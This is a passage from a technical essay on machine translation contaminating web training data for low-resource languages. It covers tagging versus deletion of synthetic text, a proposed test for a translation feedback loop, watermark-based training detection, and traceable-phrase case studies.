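*No Language Left Behind* tagged each machine-made training pair by putting a special token in front of it. It compared using no tags, one tag for all secondary data, and a different tag for each source, such as mined sentence pairs or the output of a statistical system. Using one tag helped, and using a different tag for each source helped more. Web corpora rarely record which system produced a page, so a corpus builder could usually apply only the single tag.

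In those back-translations, the machine-made text was on the input side. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) is closer to web contamination because its model was trained with machine-made sentences on the output side. Mixing these sentences with human translations, without tagging them, more than doubled the BLEU score over the baseline. Tagging them improved the score slightly more, but the difference was not significant.

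The order of training may matter as much as the tag. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) trained a low-resource translation system on machine-made data and then on human data, which worked better than tagging. The reverse order brought no improvement. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues' models improved when a little ordinary web text came last in training.

*Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025) compared deletion and marking in a different setting, where a language model consults translated documents while answering a question. One version left out documents that scored below 3.5 on all three measures: accuracy of meaning, grammar and fluency. The other kept every document and showed the model each document's scores. Leaving documents out could help when many documents were in the user's language, but showing the scores gave more consistent gains across languages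 and models.

Tagging a corpus does not correct the detector's mistakes. At 80% contamination, the tagged part would be 93% machine-translated, but the untagged part would still be 60% machine-translated, so a model set to write in the "untagged" style would imitate mostly machine translation. Tagging does have the advantage of keeping the 400 wrongly flagged native documents in the corpus.

Down-weighting flagged documents is a compromise between keeping and deleting them. If they count a quarter as much as the others, the native share of the weighted training data rises from 20% to 31%, compared with 40% after deletion. For a small language, the most promising combination is probably to delete only the pages that several methods flag, tag or down-weight the other suspects, and finish training on text that people have verified as native. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on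 a general language model trained on a real crawl.

### A test for the feedback loop

A detector that measures contamination can't show that a feedback loop exists, since the same contamination would be there if no model's output had ever returned to the web. Evidence for a loop requires a signature specific to one translation system. General traits, such as a poorer vocabulary, have too many possible causes. The wrong phrase suggested earlier would work best if the system that produced it has since been retired. A test could have four steps:

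1. Find the phrase in stored output of the system or on pages that its plug-ins translated. Check that it is absent from text written before the system supported the language, and from the output of other systems.
2. Count the phrase in dated crawls, using only pages that appear for the first time, and remove copies.
3. Give the same prompts to models trained on crawls from before and after the phrase spread, and record which of them use it.
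4. Look for the phrase on new pages published after the system's retirement, and establish that a later model wrote those pages.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the phrase appears by chance in 1 of every 10,000 native pages, and that it appears in 1 of every 100 of the system's translations. Among 100,000 new pages, about 10 would contain the phrase if the system had translated none of them, and about 307 would if it had translated 30%. That increase would be easy to see even if nobody could classify most of the individual pages.

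The last step is possible because Google began to replace its statistical system in late 2016. If a phrase that only that system produced still appeared on newly written pages years later, the main explanations would be that someone copied an old page, people picked up the phrase, or a later model learned it. Removing copies deals with the first, and interviewing native speakers could help with the second. To confirm that a model learned the phrase from the old translations, researchers would also need to compare models trained with and without those pages, as described earlier.

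Watermarks offer a statistical version of the third step. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) tests whether one model was trained on the watermarked output of another. The watermark's owner checks whether the suspect model chooses watermark-favoured words more often than expected by chance. The test counts each repeated word pattern only once, because repetition could otherwise cause a false alarm. According to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), the test is more sensitive when watermarked text makes up more of the training data, and its sensitivity also depends on the size of the model. If a company watermarked its translations, the effect should be easiest to find in languages where those translations dominate. The test would show only whether a model was trained on the translations, not whether that model's output returned to the web.

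Nobody appears to have shown a complete loop for machine translation, or traced the translationese that Valentini and colleagues found in model-written text to translated training data.

The closest case of a traceable phrase is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) followed in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. It arose when someone digitised two papers from the 1950s and the software joined words from neighbouring columns. It reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When given passages from the original papers, GPT-3 consistently completed them with the term, while GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell et al. consider Common Crawl the most likely route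 into the models' training data. The phrase had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025 and became more common in the 2020s. But it didn't come from one translation system's regular output, and they did not establish that a model wrote any particular paper.

*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) describes another case, in which a translation model's Greenlandic training text contained a little Danish. Training the model on its own translations increased the contamination. Filtering the synthetic text by round-trip translation and language identification reduced the Danish and clearly improved the Greenlandic translations, although the same filter made little difference in most languages. This is a feedback loop in a low-resource language, but the contaminant was Danish, and the synthetic text was never published or crawled.
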